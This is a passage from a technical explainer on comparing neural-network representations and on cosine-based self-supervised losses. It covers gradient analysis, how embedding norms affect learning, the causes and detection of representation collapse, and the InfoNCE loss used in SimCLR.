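Ding, Denain and Steinhardt note in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that widely used indices disagree on questions as basic as whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that Procrustes generally tracked changes in behaviour better than CKA in tests on BERT and image networks. It also reports that both indices did better than those based on canonical correlation in another study, which deleted units from image networks.

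Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) built *ReSi*, a benchmark that compares 24 similarity indices across 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. They argue that similarity between networks has no general ground truth, so they use six tests with different standards. In one test, they check whether networks with less similar representations also make more different predictions. In another, they train groups of networks on labels with different amounts of random error, and check whether an index rates networks from the same group as more alike than networks from different groups.

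An index that passes one of these tests may fail another. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test new indices, describes their performance as "very task-dependent". It is therefore hard to recommend one index for every task. Procrustes is the safer choice when information in low-variance directions matters, while comparing nearest neighbours suits questions about search.

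With model stitching, researchers can directly test whether one network can use another's vectors. They feed the output of one network's early layers into the later layers of another, usually through a small trained layer that translates between their coordinates, and measure how well the combined network performs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared stitching with CKA on two image datasets, using artificial inputs that the first network represents in the same way as real ones. On these inputs, CKA could differ considerably from the similarity that stitching measured.

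## Cosine distance as a loss function

Cosine distance can also serve as a training loss. For each positive pair, gradient descent changes the weights to shrink the angle between the two embeddings. A network trained only on this loss can collapse, giving every input the same embedding. Even when something else prevents collapse, an embedding's length affects how fast training changes its direction, although the loss itself ignores length.

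### The gradient

Let z be an embedding and z′ its partner in a positive pair, and let u and u′ be the same two vectors scaled to length one. Cosine distance is 1 − cos θ, and the constant 1 doesn't affect the gradient, so we can work with the negative cosine similarity:

loss = −cos θ = −(z·u′) / ‖z‖

Both the top and the bottom of the fraction depend on z. The gradient of z·u′ is u′ and the gradient of ‖z‖ is u, so the quotient rule gives

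gradient = −(u′ − cos θ u) / ‖z‖

The vector cos θ u is the part of u′ that lies along z. Subtracting it leaves the part at right angles to z, which has length sin θ, so the gradient has size sin θ / ‖z‖, regardless of the partner's length. Gradient descent therefore moves z at right angles to its current direction, towards its partner's direction.

If a = (3, 4) again and its partner is c = (4, 3), their unit vectors are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and their cosine is 0.96. The part of c's unit vector perpendicular to a is (0.224, −0.168), which has length 0.28. Dividing it by a's norm of 5 gives a pull of (0.0448, −0.0336), whose dot product with a is zero.

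The same result follows without calculus. Lengthening z leaves its cosines unchanged, so the gradient has no component along z. If z is twice as long, its tip must move twice as far to turn by the same angle, so the gradient is half as large. This reasoning applies to every loss that depends on the embeddings only through their cosines, including InfoNCE. *Deep Metric Learning with Spherical Embedding* (Zhang, Li and Zhang, 2020) proves that the gradient is perpendicular to the embedding for all such losses built from pairs.

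### Comparison with Euclidean distance

The squared Euclidean distance ‖z − z′‖² has the gradient 2(z − z′) with respect to z. A gradient descent step moves z straight towards z′, which changes its length as well as its direction. If the partner is c, a first gets slightly shorter, because the straight line between two points on a circle passes inside the circle. If the partner is (8, 6), a gets longer. A cosine loss has the same gradient at a in both cases, because c and (8, 6) point in the same direction.

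The two losses also respond differently to the overall scale. The table compares them for two perpendicular vectors of equal length, when we move one of them by a single step at a learning rate of 0.01. (The learning rate is the number that multiplies the gradient to give the step.)

| | Both vectors have norm 1 | Both vectors have norm 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine: size of gradient | 1 | 0.1 |
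| Cosine: turn in one step | 0.57° | 0.0057° |
| Squared Euclidean: size of gradient | 2.83 | 28.3 |
| Squared Euclidean: turn in one step | 1.17° | 1.17° |

Making both vectors ten times as long doesn't change the angle by which a gradient step on the Euclidean loss rotates a vector, but it divides the angle for a step on the cosine loss by a hundred. At norm 10, the Euclidean gradient is 283 times as large as the cosine gradient, so anyone who swaps one loss for the other will probably have to choose a new learning rate.

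An advantage of cosine distance over squared Euclidean distance is that a network cannot reduce the loss just by shrinking its embeddings. Halving both vectors cuts their squared Euclidean distance to a quarter but does not change the angle between them, so their cosine distance stays the same.

### Opposite vectors

The gradient of a cosine loss is largest when two vectors are 90 degrees apart and shrinks to zero as the angle approaches 0 or 180 degrees. Near 0 this is harmless, because the vectors are already nearly aligned. Near 180 degrees it is a problem, because the vectors are furthest from aligned but the gradient is small. At 170 degrees the gradient is 17% of its maximum, and at exactly 180 degrees it is zero, so the loss doesn't move the vectors closer together.

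This matters little. Draganov and colleagues counted the positive pairs that were more than 90 degrees apart during training. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, 26% of SimSiam's positive pairs and 2% of SimCLR's were that far apart after one epoch (one pass through the training images). After 16 epochs, the share was at most 1% for both. Most pairs over 90 degrees are probably also far from 180, since random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

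### Why longer embeddings learn more slowly

A step on a cosine loss moves z at right angles to itself, so the old vector and the step are the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the new vector is the long side. With a learning rate of γ, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖z_new‖² = ‖z‖² + γ² sin²θ / ‖z‖²

Each gradient step makes the embedding longer unless the angle is exactly 0 or 180 degrees. For example, at a learning rate of 0.1, one step increases an embedding's norm from 1 to 1.005 if it is perpendicular to the vector it is compared with.

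According to Draganov and colleagues, *NormFace* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2017), a study of face recognition, was the first paper to identify this growth. The growth comes from taking steps of finite size. If the steps were infinitely small, z would follow a circle and keep its length.

The growth also slows as ‖z‖ rises, because the added term shrinks. If the partner always stayed at a right angle to z, ‖z‖⁴ would increase by about 2γ² per step. Going from norm 1 to norm 10 would then take about 500,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, or about 5,000 at a learning rate of 1. How much direct growth matters therefore depends heavily on the learning rate and the embeddings' initial norms.

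Length slows learning twice over. A longer embedding has a smaller gradient, and a step of a given size turns it by a smaller angle. The tangent of the turn is

γ sin θ / ‖z‖²

so an embedding of norm 10 turns about a hundred times as slowly as one of norm 1. Very short embeddings have the opposite problem. At a learning rate of 0.1, a vector of norm 0.1 with a perpendicular partner turns by 84 degrees in one step and ends up with a norm of about 1.

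Draganov and colleagues also state that when both embeddings in a pair have norm ρ and both move, a step raises the cosine by less than 2γ sin²θ / ρ². The bound holds for angles up to 90 degrees but can fail at larger angles, because they overlook a change of sign in the proof. For unit vectors 120 degrees apart and a learning rate of 0.1, the cosine rises by 0.156, while the bound is 0.150. The error is small and doesn't affect the conclusion that progress falls with the square of the norm.

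In *The Hidden Pitfalls of the Cosine Similarity Loss*, Draganov, Vadgama and Bekkers (2024) compared the effects of vector norm and starting angle. They applied cosine gradients directly to pairs of random vectors in 20 dimensions until the average cosine similarity within pairs passed 0.999. This took about 100 times as long when the norms were large, and about twice as long when the starting angles were large.

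How much a large norm slows a vector's turning depends on the optimizer, the rule that converts gradients into steps. The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues shows that the angle turned per step is inversely proportional to the square of the norm under plain gradient descent, and also under momentum, which adds a share of previous steps to each new one. Under Adam, which divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, the angle is inversely proportional to the norm itself. Adam's division cancels the effect of the smaller gradient, but a longer vector still needs a longer step to turn by the same angle.

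### Normalizing doesn't remove the effect

The norm still matters even if the network scales every embedding to length one before computing the loss. Gradient descent changes the weights that produce the unscaled embedding z, so the gradient has to pass back through the division by ‖z‖. This introduces the same factor of 1/‖z‖ and removes any part of the gradient along z.

Squared error between normalized embeddings has the same problem because it is twice the cosine distance. Its gradient is also twice the cosine gradient, so under plain gradient descent, using it is equivalent to doubling the learning rate of a cosine loss. Only squared error between the raw embeddings behaves like the Euclidean loss in the table.

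### Embeddings that share weights

The equation for the growing norm assumes that each embedding can change independently, but an encoder computes all its embeddings with the same weights. A training step that lowers the loss for one input can therefore shorten the embedding of another.

Suppose an encoder multiplies each input by one weight matrix. Two inputs of length 1 have a dot product of 0.5, and their embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, −1). The first embedding is paired with a partner at (0, 1). At a learning rate of 0.1, a gradient step on the cosine distance between this pair adds (0, 0.1) to the first embedding, increasing its norm from 1 to about 1.005. Because the two inputs have a dot product of 0.5, the same weight update adds half as much, (0, 0.05), to the second embedding, reducing its norm from 1 to 0.95.

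The decrease in norm is proportional to the learning rate and the increase to its square, so with small steps the decrease can easily be larger. Draganov and colleagues saw SimSiam's norms shrink even without a penalty on the weights. The equation therefore can't be used to predict whether norms will rise or fall in a real network. In either case, the gradient at each embedding has the factor 1/‖z‖.

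### Why a softmax over cosines needs a scale factor

Face-recognition researchers ran into another problem when they used cosines in a softmax. A face-recognition network often learns by classifying photographs of known people. It stores one vector for each person, takes the dot product of each vector with the photograph's embedding, and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. But the system later compares embeddings by cosine to decide whether two new photographs show the same person. *NormFace* removes this mismatch by using cosines in training too. This and a related method improved results by 0.2% to 0.4% on LFW, a standard face benchmark on which the two models tested already scored over 98%.

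Replacing dot products with cosines doesn't work well by itself, because cosines are too small for a softmax with many classes. Suppose there are 1,000 people whose vectors are at right angles to one another, and a photograph's embedding points exactly at the right person. The correct cosine is 1 and the other 999 are 0. The softmax gives the right person a probability of

e¹ / (e¹ + 999) = 0.0027

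The photograph is in the best possible place, but the loss is still high, and its gradients are nearly the same as for a badly placed photograph. With raw dot products, training could fix this by lengthening the vectors. With cosines, the designer must multiply every score by a number s. With s = 10 the probability rises to 0.96, and with s = 20 it is within a few millionths of 1.

*Heated-Up Softmax Embedding* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2018) points out that multiplying by s is the same as dividing by a temperature of 1/s, and shows that the scale also determines which examples influence training most. For two classes, the table gives the size of the loss gradient with respect to the correct cosine, s(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. Each column uses a different value for the correct cosine minus the wrong one.

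| Scale s | Behind by 0.2 | Ahead by 0.1 | Ahead by 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 8.8 | 2.7 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.005 | Practically 0 |

At a scale of 1, an easily classified example still produces a gradient more than half as large as a misclassified one does, which makes training inefficient. At 100, training corrects misclassified examples but stops moving an example once it is barely on the right side of the decision boundary. The embeddings of each class then stay spread out, which makes them harder to compare by cosine later. Zhang, Yu and colleagues therefore start with a fairly large scale, then train further with a smaller one (a higher temperature) to bring each class's embeddings closer together. This matched or beat the best existing methods on their benchmarks.

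The scale factor multiplies the gradients of all embeddings alike, so it can't correct for differences in their norms.

### Making the norms equal

If some embeddings are longer than others, they learn at different speeds. Under plain gradient descent, an embedding of norm 5 turns nine times as fast as one of norm 15 that has the same angles to other embeddings. Zhang, Li and Zhang found widely spread norms in networks that they trained on photographs of birds and cars with a cosine-based loss. They added a penalty to the loss:

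penalty = average of (‖z‖ − μ)²

where μ is the average norm in the current batch, the group of examples that the network processes in one step. The penalty shortens long embeddings and lengthens short ones. They report better results with it on image retrieval, face recognition and contrastive self-supervised learning.

Draganov and colleagues object that this penalty does not constrain the average norm. If every embedding had norm 15, the penalty would be zero, but training would still be slow.

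In 2018, Zhang, Yu and colleagues tried removing the division by ‖z‖ from the gradient. This brought no significant improvement, probably because the norms in their networks were already very similar. When all norms are equal, removing the division multiplies every gradient by the same number, which has the same effect on the encoder as raising its learning rate.

### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at every step, which tends to shorten the embeddings. Most self-supervised methods already use it. Draganov and colleagues (2024) measured its effect on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL, which, like SimSiam, trains only on positive pairs. They classified each image by its nearest neighbours among the embeddings. The table gives the accuracy, with the embedding norm in brackets.

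| Weight decay | SimCLR | SimSiam | BYOL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.3% (16.4) | 47.9% (31.4) | 47.3% (30.1) |
| 0.000005 | 75.7% (13.5) | 48.2% (24.5) | 47.8% (23.2) |
| 0.0005 | 81.3% (0.41) | 73.3% (0.81) | 74.3% (0.70) |
| 0.005 | 54.0% (0.10) | 57.2% (0.47) | 78.0% (0.45) |
| 0.05 | 10.0% (0) | 10.0% (0) | 10.0% (0) |

Moderate weight decay raised SimSiam's accuracy by 25 points and SimCLR's by 6. Too much weight decay shrank the embeddings to zero, and accuracy fell to 10%, chance level for ten classes.

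The norm can't be the only cause of these differences. At a weight decay of 0.005, SimSiam and BYOL had almost the same norm, but their accuracies differed by 21 points. Weight decay also acts on every layer, so it may raise or lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the final embedding.

### Smaller starting weights

Weight decay takes time to shorten the embeddings, so they can still be long early in training. Draganov and colleagues therefore combined weight decay with what they call cut-initialization, which divides all the starting weights by a constant (3 for SimCLR and 9 for SimSiam). They also tested a direct correction that multiplies each embedding's gradient by the embedding's norm.

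They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, for 500 epochs. Besides the usual datasets, they used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far more images than others. In the imbalanced CIFAR-10, the largest class has 5,000 images and the smallest about 130. Flowers102, a set of flower photographs, is naturally imbalanced. The table shows nearest-neighbour accuracy in percent.

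| Method and dataset | Default | Smaller starting weights | Rescaled gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | 85.2 | 87.0 | 86.5 |
| SimCLR, CIFAR-100 | 51.9 | 52.6 | 54.0 |
| SimCLR, ImageNet-100 | 59.4 | 60.9 | Failed |
| SimCLR, imbalanced CIFAR-10 | 56.5 | 61.1 | 61.3 |
| SimCLR, imbalanced CIFAR-100 | 24.3 | 26.3 | 29.1 |
| SimCLR, Flowers102 | 42.6 | 61.6 | 47.2 |
| SimSiam, CIFAR-10 | 87.0 | 89.0 | Failed |
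| SimSiam, CIFAR-100 | 61.1 | 61.5 | Failed |
| SimSiam, ImageNet-100 | 62.0 | 67.2 | Failed |
| SimSiam, imbalanced CIFAR-10 | 47.0 | 61.7 | Failed |
| SimSiam, imbalanced CIFAR-100 | 21.6 | 31.5 | Failed |
| SimSiam, Flowers102 | 22.5 | 39.9 | Failed |

Smaller starting weights improved every result, and the largest gains came on imbalanced data. Draganov and colleagues suggest that imbalanced data spreads out the norms, which destabilizes training.

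Another explanation is that the networks hadn't finished learning. The imbalanced CIFAR-10 has about 15,000 images, compared with 50,000 in the full training set, so 500 epochs on it contain about as many steps as 150 epochs on the full set. In the 2024 paper's SimSiam results on the full set, smaller starting weights raised accuracy from 67.1% to 77.7% after 100 epochs, but by only 2 points after 500 epochs. Much of the 14.7-point gain on the imbalanced set may likewise disappear with more training.

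BYOL shows the same pattern on ImageNet-100. Smaller starting weights raised its accuracy from 26.0% to 54.2% after 100 epochs, but only from 67.7% to 68.6% after 500. SimSiam's gain there looks more lasting. Between epochs 300 and 500, the default version improved only from 61.1% to 62.0%, while the altered version rose from 63.7% to 67.2%.

Even the faster start depends on the batch size and on how much the starting weights are reduced. In a test of SimSiam with batches of 1,024 images, smaller starting weights raised accuracy after 100 epochs from 32.6% to 44.3%. With batches of 256, they lowered it from 46.1% to 43.1%. After 500 epochs, the two versions were within 1.5 points of each other at every batch size. Dividing SimCLR's starting weights by 8 instead of 2 made it worse than the default on CIFAR-100 after 100 epochs.

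Dividing all the weights changes more than the embedding norm. ResNet-50 contains batch normalization layers, which rescale each unit's outputs using their mean and spread over the batch. For the weights just before these layers, this largely cancels the effect of their scale on the output, so they change direction faster when they are smaller, as the embeddings do. The experiment can't separate the embeddings' contribution to the gain from that of these layers.

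As a check, the 2024 paper tested the change on DINO, a self-supervised method whose loss it describes as independent of cosine similarity. DINO's accuracy on ImageNet-100 after 100 epochs fell from 43.7% to 29.0%, while two versions of MoCo, which uses InfoNCE, gained 4 to 5 points. This supports a link between the change's benefit and cosine losses, but DINO also differs from MoCo in other ways.

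### Rescaling the gradient

Multiplying each embedding's gradient by the embedding's norm is a more direct test, because it doesn't change the network's initial weights or outputs. It changes the gradient's size from sin θ / ‖z‖ to sin θ. The default learning rates no longer suited the network after this change, so Draganov and colleagues divided the base rate by six and raised it gradually over the first 100 epochs instead of the first 10.

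This improved SimCLR's accuracy by about 5 points on each of the three imbalanced datasets and by 1 to 2 points on the ordinary versions of CIFAR. Training failed to converge on ImageNet-100 and also failed for methods that train only on positive pairs, such as SimSiam. The researchers used the first fairly stable learning-rate schedule they found and didn't tune it further, so better settings might avoid some of these failures.

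Rescaling stops the gradient from shrinking as the embedding grows, but length still slows learning because a longer embedding turns less for a given step. With rescaling, a direct step also raises the squared norm by γ² sin²θ regardless of the embedding's length, whereas without it the increase shrinks as the embedding grows.

The rescaled gradient isn't the gradient of any loss. If it were, adding it up along every path between the same two points would give the same total. Suppose we turn a vector from pointing at its partner to pointing directly away. At norm 1 the total is 2, the full range of the cosine. At norm 2 the total is 4. Lengthening or shortening the vector adds nothing, so if we start at norm 1, lengthen the vector to norm 2, turn it, and shorten it back to norm 1, the total is 4 instead of 2.

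Draganov and colleagues do not explain why methods without negative pairs are more sensitive to the norm. They also suggest that slower learning for long embeddings might sometimes help. Typical examples of a class tend to have long embeddings, so they would move less when a network trains on new data and could help keep the rest of the class in place.

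## Why similarity alone leads to collapse

A loss that only pulls positive pairs together reaches its minimum when the encoder gives every input the same embedding. Researchers call this complete collapse. A collapsed encoder is useless because it gives an image of a cat the same embedding as an image of a car.

### The constant solution

Suppose an encoder f maps every input to the same non-zero vector c. Then for any positive pair (x, x′),

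cosine similarity(f(x), f(x′)) = c·c / (‖c‖ ‖c‖) = 1

Every pair has a cosine distance of 0, and no encoder can do better, because cosine distance is never negative.

Cosine distance is 0 whenever two embeddings point in the same direction, so an encoder that multiplied the fixed vector c by the total brightness of each image would also have a loss of 0.

A useful encoder can at best match this score. Two crops of a photograph rarely show exactly the same thing, so an encoder that records what each crop contains usually gives them slightly different embeddings and has a loss above 0.

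*Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) proves a similar result for squared Euclidean distance. The result holds even if the network must also predict the embeddings of hidden image patches, because the predictor can output the same constant. Stop-gradient on the predictor's targets doesn't remove this constant solution, because blocking a gradient doesn't change the value of the loss.

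### Four premises

The argument that training will end in collapse rests on four premises. Each family of remedies denies one of the first three.

| Premise | Remedies that deny it |
| --- | --- |
| The loss rewards only agreement within positive pairs | Negative pairs, and penalties that keep embeddings spread out |
| Both vectors of a pair come from networks that training can change | Fixed targets |
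| The optimizer follows the full gradient through both vectors | Stop-gradient, which treats one of the vectors as a constant |
| The network can produce a constant | None of these families |

Negative pairs and spread penalties make the constant encoder score badly. So do fixed targets, provided that they differ between inputs. Stop-gradient leaves the constant encoder's score as it was and changes only the path that training takes. (In practice it also needs a predictor.)

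An ordinary network can easily produce the same output for every input. If the last layer's weights are all zero, its output is always its bias vector. Batch normalization usually still allows constant output, because after giving each coordinate a fixed spread across the batch, it multiplies the coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. If the scale is zero, only the offset remains.

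### When training reaches the constant solution

A constant solution exists, but gradient descent won't necessarily reach it. Suppose an encoder measures one number t in each crop and outputs the vector (1, wt), where w is the only trainable weight. The crops of image A give t = 1.5 and 0.5, and those of image B give −1.5 and −0.5. Image C is ambiguous, and its crops give 1 and −1. The table shows the cosine distance between the two crops of each image, and the cosine similarity between the first crops of A and B.

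| w | Distance within A (same for B) | Distance within C | Similarity of A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.132 | 1 | −0.38 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 1.98 | −0.99 |

If we train on A and B alone, the loss is low both when w is near zero and when w is large. Near zero, all the embeddings lie close to (1, 0), which is collapse. When w is large, A's embeddings point up and B's point down, so the encoder separates the images. The loss peaks at w ≈ 1.15, so gradient descent leads to collapse if w starts between 0 and that value, and separates the images if w starts above it.

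Adding image C removes the useful solution. A large w now makes the representations of C's two crops point in opposite directions, and the average loss over the three images increases with w for all positive w. Gradient descent therefore leads to collapse from any starting point.

Real networks have many more weights, but whether they collapse can also depend on where they start. *SADL* (2026) studied networks that learn by predicting embeddings and found that, from the start of training, a component shared by different inputs dominated the encoder's output. Half of the ten random starts ended in collapse. The networks had a safeguard, but it came after a layer that removes the shared component, so it couldn't correct the problem. A constraint applied directly to the encoder reduced the collapse rate to zero.

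### The experiment without stop-gradient

In *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, Chen and He (2020) showed that a large image network does reach the constant solution. They trained SimSiam on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with and without stop-gradient, and changed nothing else. SimSiam's loss is the negative cosine similarity, which can't go below −1. After 100 epochs, they trained a linear classifier on the frozen representations.

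"Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning" measures how much the outputs vary by scaling each output to length one and taking the standard deviation of each coordinate across images. If the outputs point equally in all directions, this is about 1/√d, or 0.022 for the paper's 2,048 dimensions.

| Run | Loss | Standard deviation per coordinate | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With stop-gradient | Above −1 | Near 0.022 | 67.7% |
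| Without stop-gradient | −1 almost at once | 0 | 0.1% |
| With stop-gradient, but an untrained predictor | Stayed high | Not reported | 1.5% |

Without stop-gradient, the network reached the lowest possible loss but classified no better than chance. The run with an untrained predictor had very low accuracy too, but its loss stayed high, so Chen and He don't count it as collapse. They warn that chance-level accuracy alone doesn't prove collapse, because a network whose loss diverges can score just as badly.

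The runs with and without stop-gradient used the same batch normalization, so batch normalization did not prevent the collapse. It wasn't needed to avoid collapse either. When Chen and He kept stop-gradient but removed batch normalization from the projection and prediction layers, accuracy fell to 34.6%, but the outputs did not collapse.

### The linear case

For linear networks, there is a proof that training through both branches always ends in collapse, but it concerns squared Euclidean distance. Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, consider an encoder that multiplies its input by a matrix A and a predictor that multiplies the embedding by a matrix B. For two views x and y of the same data point, the loss is the average of

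½‖BAx − Ay‖² + ½λ(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

where λ > 0 sets the strength of the weight decay. Ponce and colleagues prove that if gradient descent takes infinitely small steps on this loss, A always shrinks to zero. Tian and colleagues had proved this in 2021 under more assumptions.

The proof tracks the size of A over time t:

d/dt (½‖A‖²) = −(average of ‖BAx − Ay‖²) − λ‖A‖²

Halving A halves every prediction error, whatever B is, so minimizing the squared error always shrinks A towards zero. Weight decay also shrinks A, and no term in the loss opposes this, so ‖A‖² falls at least as fast as e^(−2λt).

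The guarantee in this proof comes from weight decay, which would shrink A to zero even if the error term vanished. By the same equation, A also shrinks to zero without weight decay if y varies in every direction in ways that x can't predict, because the average squared error is then at least some fixed multiple of ‖A‖².

#### What changes under cosine

A network can't reduce a cosine loss by shrinking its embeddings, so the error term disappears from the equation, leaving only weight decay. The zero vector isn't a solution either, because it has no direction.

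Ponce and colleagues note that a linear encoder can't output a non-zero constant, but it can still give all embeddings the same direction. The brightness encoder described earlier is linear, since total brightness is a sum of pixel values, and it gives the same direction to the embedding of every image that isn't completely black.

Halvagal, Laborieux and Zenke (2022), in *Implicit variance regularization in non-contrastive SSL*, compared squared-distance and cosine losses in a linear network that computes its predictor from the embeddings instead of training it. They derived that, without stop-gradient, the squared-distance loss shrinks the embeddings to zero, while the cosine loss makes them grow without limit. They saw both patterns when they simulated a small network.

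The derivation for cosine can't be right. It assumes infinitely small steps, and with such steps a cosine loss can't change the overall size of the weights. Halvagal and colleagues themselves show that this size stays constant without a predictor. The growth in the simulation more likely came from its finite steps.

The difference between the losses also matters for methods that keep stop-gradient. Theories based on squared distance predict that strong weight decay makes these methods collapse. But Bao (2023), in *Feature Normalization Prevents Collapse of Non-contrastive Learning Dynamics*, trained SimSiam on CIFAR-10 with much more weight decay than usual, and its accuracy did not fall to chance. Bao attributes this to normalization, which in a simplified model lets a stable solution emerge during training even when none exists at the start. Still, in tests by Draganov and colleagues, a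 weight decay of 0.05 shrank SimSiam's embeddings to zero despite normalization.

The evidence that cosine training collapses therefore comes from the constant solution and from experiments such as Chen and He's, not from the linear theorem.

### A minimal model of collapse

The loss never compares unrelated inputs, so the constant solution doesn't explain why training would move them towards each other. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) offers an explanation using a model with no network, in which gradient descent moves the embeddings directly. Each of n classes has N examples and a label, all with embeddings that can move. The loss is the squared Euclidean distance between each example's embedding and its label's.

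If every example belongs to one class, the model doesn't collapse. The examples of a class meet their label at a weighted average of their starting positions:

final label = (N × starting mean of the examples + starting label) / (N + 1)

Different classes never interact, so if their labels start at random positions, they stop at different points. These points can be close together.

Yao and colleagues then add frustration, their term for the fraction r of examples that the network can't consistently assign to one class. The model ties each of these examples to every label. In self-supervised learning, a crop showing only blue sky might be such an example, because it could come from a photograph of a beach or of a mountain.

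Any amount of frustration leads to complete collapse. At rest, each frustrated example sits at the average of all the labels, and every other example sits on its own label. A label rests at the average of its examples, so

label = (1 − r) × label + r × average of all labels

For any r above zero, this is true only if every label equals the average of all labels.

The collapse can be slow. Examples approach their labels at a rate γ, set by the learning rate, but the labels approach each other at a rate of only about γr. With 5% frustration, collapse takes about 20 times as long as fitting the examples. In this model, training first separates the classes and later merges them, while the loss falls throughout.

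Yao and colleagues saw this pattern in real networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the training images rose quickly and then declined, although the loss kept falling. The smallest distance between any two labels also shrank. With stop-gradient and an added linear layer, the MNIST network's labels stayed apart and its accuracy stayed high throughout the 200-epoch run.

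The shrinking distance is weaker evidence than the falling accuracy. Yao and colleagues point out that in a linear version of the experiment, the network can reduce squared distance by shrinking everything, even without frustration. Uniform shrinking brings the labels closer together but doesn't change which label is nearest to an example, so it can't explain a loss of accuracy.

A cosine loss prevents this kind of shrinking but not frustration. In the earlier example with one trainable weight, image C has the same effect, because the representations of its crops match only if the encoder discards the feature that separates A from B.

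The model leaves out momentum, weight decay and the randomness of training on small batches. It also can't predict accuracy directly, because in the model all the unambiguous examples of a class end up at a single point, while in a real network they stay somewhat spread out. It explains the order of events better than the size or timing of the decline in a particular network.

### Detecting collapse

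A falling loss isn't evidence of learning, because a collapsed network has the lowest possible loss. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) warns that even with an added penalty against collapse, the total loss tends to level off near the same value whether or not the encoder has collapsed. The loss can also fail to track accuracy in a run that hasn't collapsed. When Ponce and colleagues trained a video network with stop-gradient, the loss reached its lowest value early, but accuracy declined only late in training.

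A better check, used by Chen and He, is to measure the standard deviation of each coordinate across many inputs after scaling the embeddings to length one. Without the scaling, the brightness encoder would pass the check because its embeddings differ in length.

Another check is to compare the mean cosine similarity of random pairs of inputs with that of positive pairs, which the loss already computes. If the network has learned to distinguish inputs, the mean should be clearly lower for random pairs. After complete collapse, both means are 1.

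The two checks measure nearly the same thing. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so the variances of the coordinates add up to 1 minus the squared length of the mean embedding. That squared length is also the mean cosine of random pairs. Hence

average variance per coordinate = (1 − mean cosine) / d

In 2,048 dimensions, the typical standard deviation falls from 0.022 at a mean cosine of 0 to 0.012 at 0.7 and 0.005 at 0.95, and it reaches exactly 0 only at a mean cosine of 1.

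A model can have a high mean cosine similarity without having collapsed completely. E5-large, for instance, has a mean of 0.70 but still ranks search results well. During training, a mean that keeps climbing towards 1 is more worrying than a high but stable one.

Both checks can also miss dimensional collapse, in which embeddings differ but fill only a few dimensions. If half the embeddings equal a unit vector v and the other half equal −v, the mean cosine is 0 and the average variance is 1/d, as in a network that hasn't collapsed, even though all the embeddings lie on a single line. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) therefore uses effective rank, which estimates how many directions the embeddings fill. *UWM-JEPA* instead trains a linear model on the frozen embeddings and tests whether that model can predict known properties of new inputs.

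A network can pass even these tests and still fail at its intended task. *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a network whose embeddings had an effective rank of 18 to 47 out of 128 and supported a linear classifier that scored 0.871. For the intended task, the embeddings provided none of the 14.379 bits of information available, while a keyword search with no training recovered 14.335 bits. After the researchers corrected the training objective, the system recovered 14.377 bits.

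## Contrastive losses: pushing unrelated inputs apart

A contrastive loss compares each input with unrelated inputs as well as with its partner, so an encoder that gives every input the same embedding gets a high loss. InfoNCE, the most common contrastive loss, prevents this complete collapse but can still leave some embedding dimensions unused. Pushing inputs apart also has side effects.

### The InfoNCE loss

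InfoNCE turns training into a multiple-choice test. For each input, the encoder has to pick out the positive partner from a line-up that also contains M negatives. Let s⁺ be the input's cosine similarity to its partner, s₁ to s_M its similarities to the negatives, and τ the temperature. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a softmax gives to the partner:

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)) ]

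The logarithm of a fraction splits into two terms:

loss = −s⁺/τ + log( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) )

The term −s⁺/τ is the cosine loss divided by the temperature, and reducing it pulls the partner closer. The other term grows with the similarity to every negative, so reducing it pushes the negatives away.

A constant encoder maps every input to the same vector, so every pair has a cosine of 1. With 255 negatives, the softmax gives each of the 256 candidates the same probability, and the loss is log 256, about 5.55, at any temperature. An encoder that gives positive pairs a cosine of 1 and negative pairs a cosine of 0 has a loss of 0.012 at a temperature of 0.1. The gradient at the constant solution is still zero, because the gradient of a cosine vanishes when two vectors point the same way. But the constant solution is no longer a minimum, because any small change that makes positive pairs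 more alike, on average, than negative pairs lowers the loss.

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced the loss in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) to train networks that predict later parts of a recording or an image. They scored the candidates with a learned matrix instead of cosine similarity. A follow-up, *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019), gave avoiding constant vectors as a reason to use a contrastive loss.

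*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes SimCLR, the best-known version for images, which compares representations by cosine similarity. SimCLR takes a batch of N photographs and makes two altered versions of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The two versions of a photograph are a positive pair, and the other 2(N − 1) images in the batch serve as negatives. Colour distortion matters because two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours. Without it, a network could match the crops by comparing colour histograms and learn little about what the photograph shows.

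### Temperature

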